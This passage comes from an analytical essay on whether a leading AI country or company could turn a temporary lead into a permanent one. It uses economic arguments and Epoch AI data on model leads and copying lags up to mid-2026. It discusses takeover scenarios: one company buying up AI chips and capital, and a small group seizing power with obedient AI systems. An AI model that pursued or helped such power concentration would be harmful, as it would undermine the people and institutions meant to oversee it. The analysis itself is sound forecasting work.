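No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Davidson imagines a sudden break that reduces output everywhere to a third of its previous level, which would leave each side's share unchanged. He thinks a leader might accept this if its economy then doubled every year or even every week, though he considers gradual separation more likely. But a leader could lose more than its rivals. In the trade model by Clark and colleagues, Britain depended far more on foreign trade after industrialising than before.

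The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that countries behind the frontier can copy discoveries that the leading country has to make itself. In his example, American AI systems advise German factory workers on how to build robots. American companies would compete for German customers, and the robots would end up in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made its own citizens richer. The British Parliament tried something similar with machinery and mostly failed.

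He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely way is for America and its allies to extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Another possibility is that a small group seizes power and uses obedient AI systems to run the economy.

Forethought also considers whether a single company could take over. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by buying most of the world's AI chips. Acquiring enough physical equipment would be harder. The world's stock of productive capital is worth about $400 trillion, so a company that started with $1 trillion would need nearly nine doublings to match it. That would take about nine months if its equipment doubled every month. Davidson estimates one doubling a year for the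 period just after AI reaches human level. At that rate the company would need almost nine years, even if the rest of the world added no capital. He thinks a takeover by one company is more plausible if a burst of improvement in AI software comes first.

A temporary lead could also become permanent if the leader claimed resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have an enormous advantage. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of the unclaimed resources. Latecomers could then resemble Europe's foragers, who often learned to farm only after farmers had taken the land.

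### Leads and lags since 2023

None of these arguments used measurements of how long AI leads last, but some now exist. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The top model changed 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

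This is what Hanson would have expected, but counting models exaggerates how often one company overtakes another. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI's models led from August 2025 to June 2026, except for about three weeks in late 2025 when Google's Gemini 3 Pro did. Most changes of leader in that period were one OpenAI model replacing another. The differences can also be tiny, as with GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, each with a margin of error of several points. In a slightly earlier edition of the scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro led for two weeks in early 2026, but in the later edition it never led.

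How long rivals take to match a model is more useful here than how long it stays first. Epoch AI compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anybody can download and run. In the first months of 2026, the best open models were four months behind on average, a gap of 8 points. Epoch notes that the gap in points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is about the same, but those two came out more than eight months apart. The lag in months depends a lot on when particular models were released, so four months could be too low.

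Copying has also required relatively little computation. Epoch's estimates suggest that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4 Pro model with about a seventh of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5, and V4 Pro got almost the same score eight months later. The figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Still, a follower can evidently save a lot of computation when it knows a method works and has better software than the leader had.

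OpenAI's o1 is an example of a leak without spying. The announcement included a graph showing that the model did better when it had more time to think. Davidson thinks the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a similar model that anyone could download.

Neither man's predictions fit very well with how companies built these models. Hanson wrote in 2008 that creating human-level intelligence by "just feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture is pure fantasy". Modern language models are built in something close to that way. But he also said that an AI would need to inherit large parts of what humans already know, and these models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Yudkowsky expected the first AI that really worked to run on a 2-gigahertz processor. At one operation per cycle, such a processor would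 need about a billion years to train GPT-5. A better design might need far less computation, but so far a team in a basement has had little chance of competing with a company that has huge data centres.

### What the index leaves out

A public index can't show how far ahead a company is before it releases a model. Epoch, for example, lists an unreleased Google DeepMind system for mathematics but gives it no score. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself. Selected partners had already been using it defensively, to find and fix bugs, before any public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before Mythos. If the model caused the increase, a few months of private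 access made a large difference in one field.

Computing power may matter more than we would expect from the models' scores. If two companies have equally good models, the one with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies. This makes little difference when people use the models mainly to answer questions. It would matter much more if the copies were doing AI research, because the company with more chips would have the larger research staff.

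Developers report that AI already does part of their research, which bears directly on Yudkowsky's argument. But the companies choose what to count, and an AI that writes most of a project's code may still depend on people to decide what is worth trying. Neither a model's score nor the share of code it writes measures the important quantity, which is how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one. This is the *k* that Yudkowsky thought was far below 1 in Engelbart's laboratory.

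If AI did most of the research, secrets might also become easier to keep. In the past, people carried much of the knowledge with them, as the cotton spinner Slater, the spy Fuchs and Engelbart's engineers did. A laboratory whose researchers were mostly machines would have fewer people who could take a job elsewhere or be recruited as spies. Rivals could still try to steal the software, and one theft would give them every AI researcher the laboratory had.

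### Which past case it resembles

Hanson's assumptions fit the spread of industry within Europe. Rivals can see that a new method works, hire people who understand it and buy most of what they need, so they follow fairly soon. The evidence up to mid-2026 looks much more like the European case than like the human lead over chimpanzees. The leading AI developers use similar methods, and models that anyone can download are less than a year behind.

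Yudkowsky's assumptions fit the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and the recent figures can't rule them out. He predicted a break from the earlier pattern once AI becomes better than people at improving AI. Short lags before that point are compatible with a very long lead after it, just as no one could have predicted later human culture from stone tools that hardly changed for more than a million years.

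Shulman's secret state project is closest to the American atomic bomb of 1945. Unlike the bomb, though, an emulation or an advanced AI could help its owner build more of them and could do the work of governing. Davidson's country resembles Western Europe in the nineteenth century, which grew far richer than the rest of the world even while its machines were on sale almost everywhere. But if he is right about accelerating growth, countries that fell behind would not get a second chance to catch up.

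The best test of Hanson's view against Yudkowsky's would be how long rivals take to reproduce an advance that an AI discovered largely by itself. Hanson's view implies that they would do so within months, as they did with o1, because their own AI systems would help them. If Yudkowsky is right, rivals could know about the advance and have plenty of chips, yet still fail to reproduce it until their own AI reached the same level.

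If the leaders were pulling away, the gap in capability would show it earlier than the lag in months. If they began to progress twice as fast and the open models stayed four months behind, the gap would grow from 8 points to 16. Tracking this would also require scores for models that companies use internally, since a developer that was pulling far ahead would have good reasons not to release its best one.
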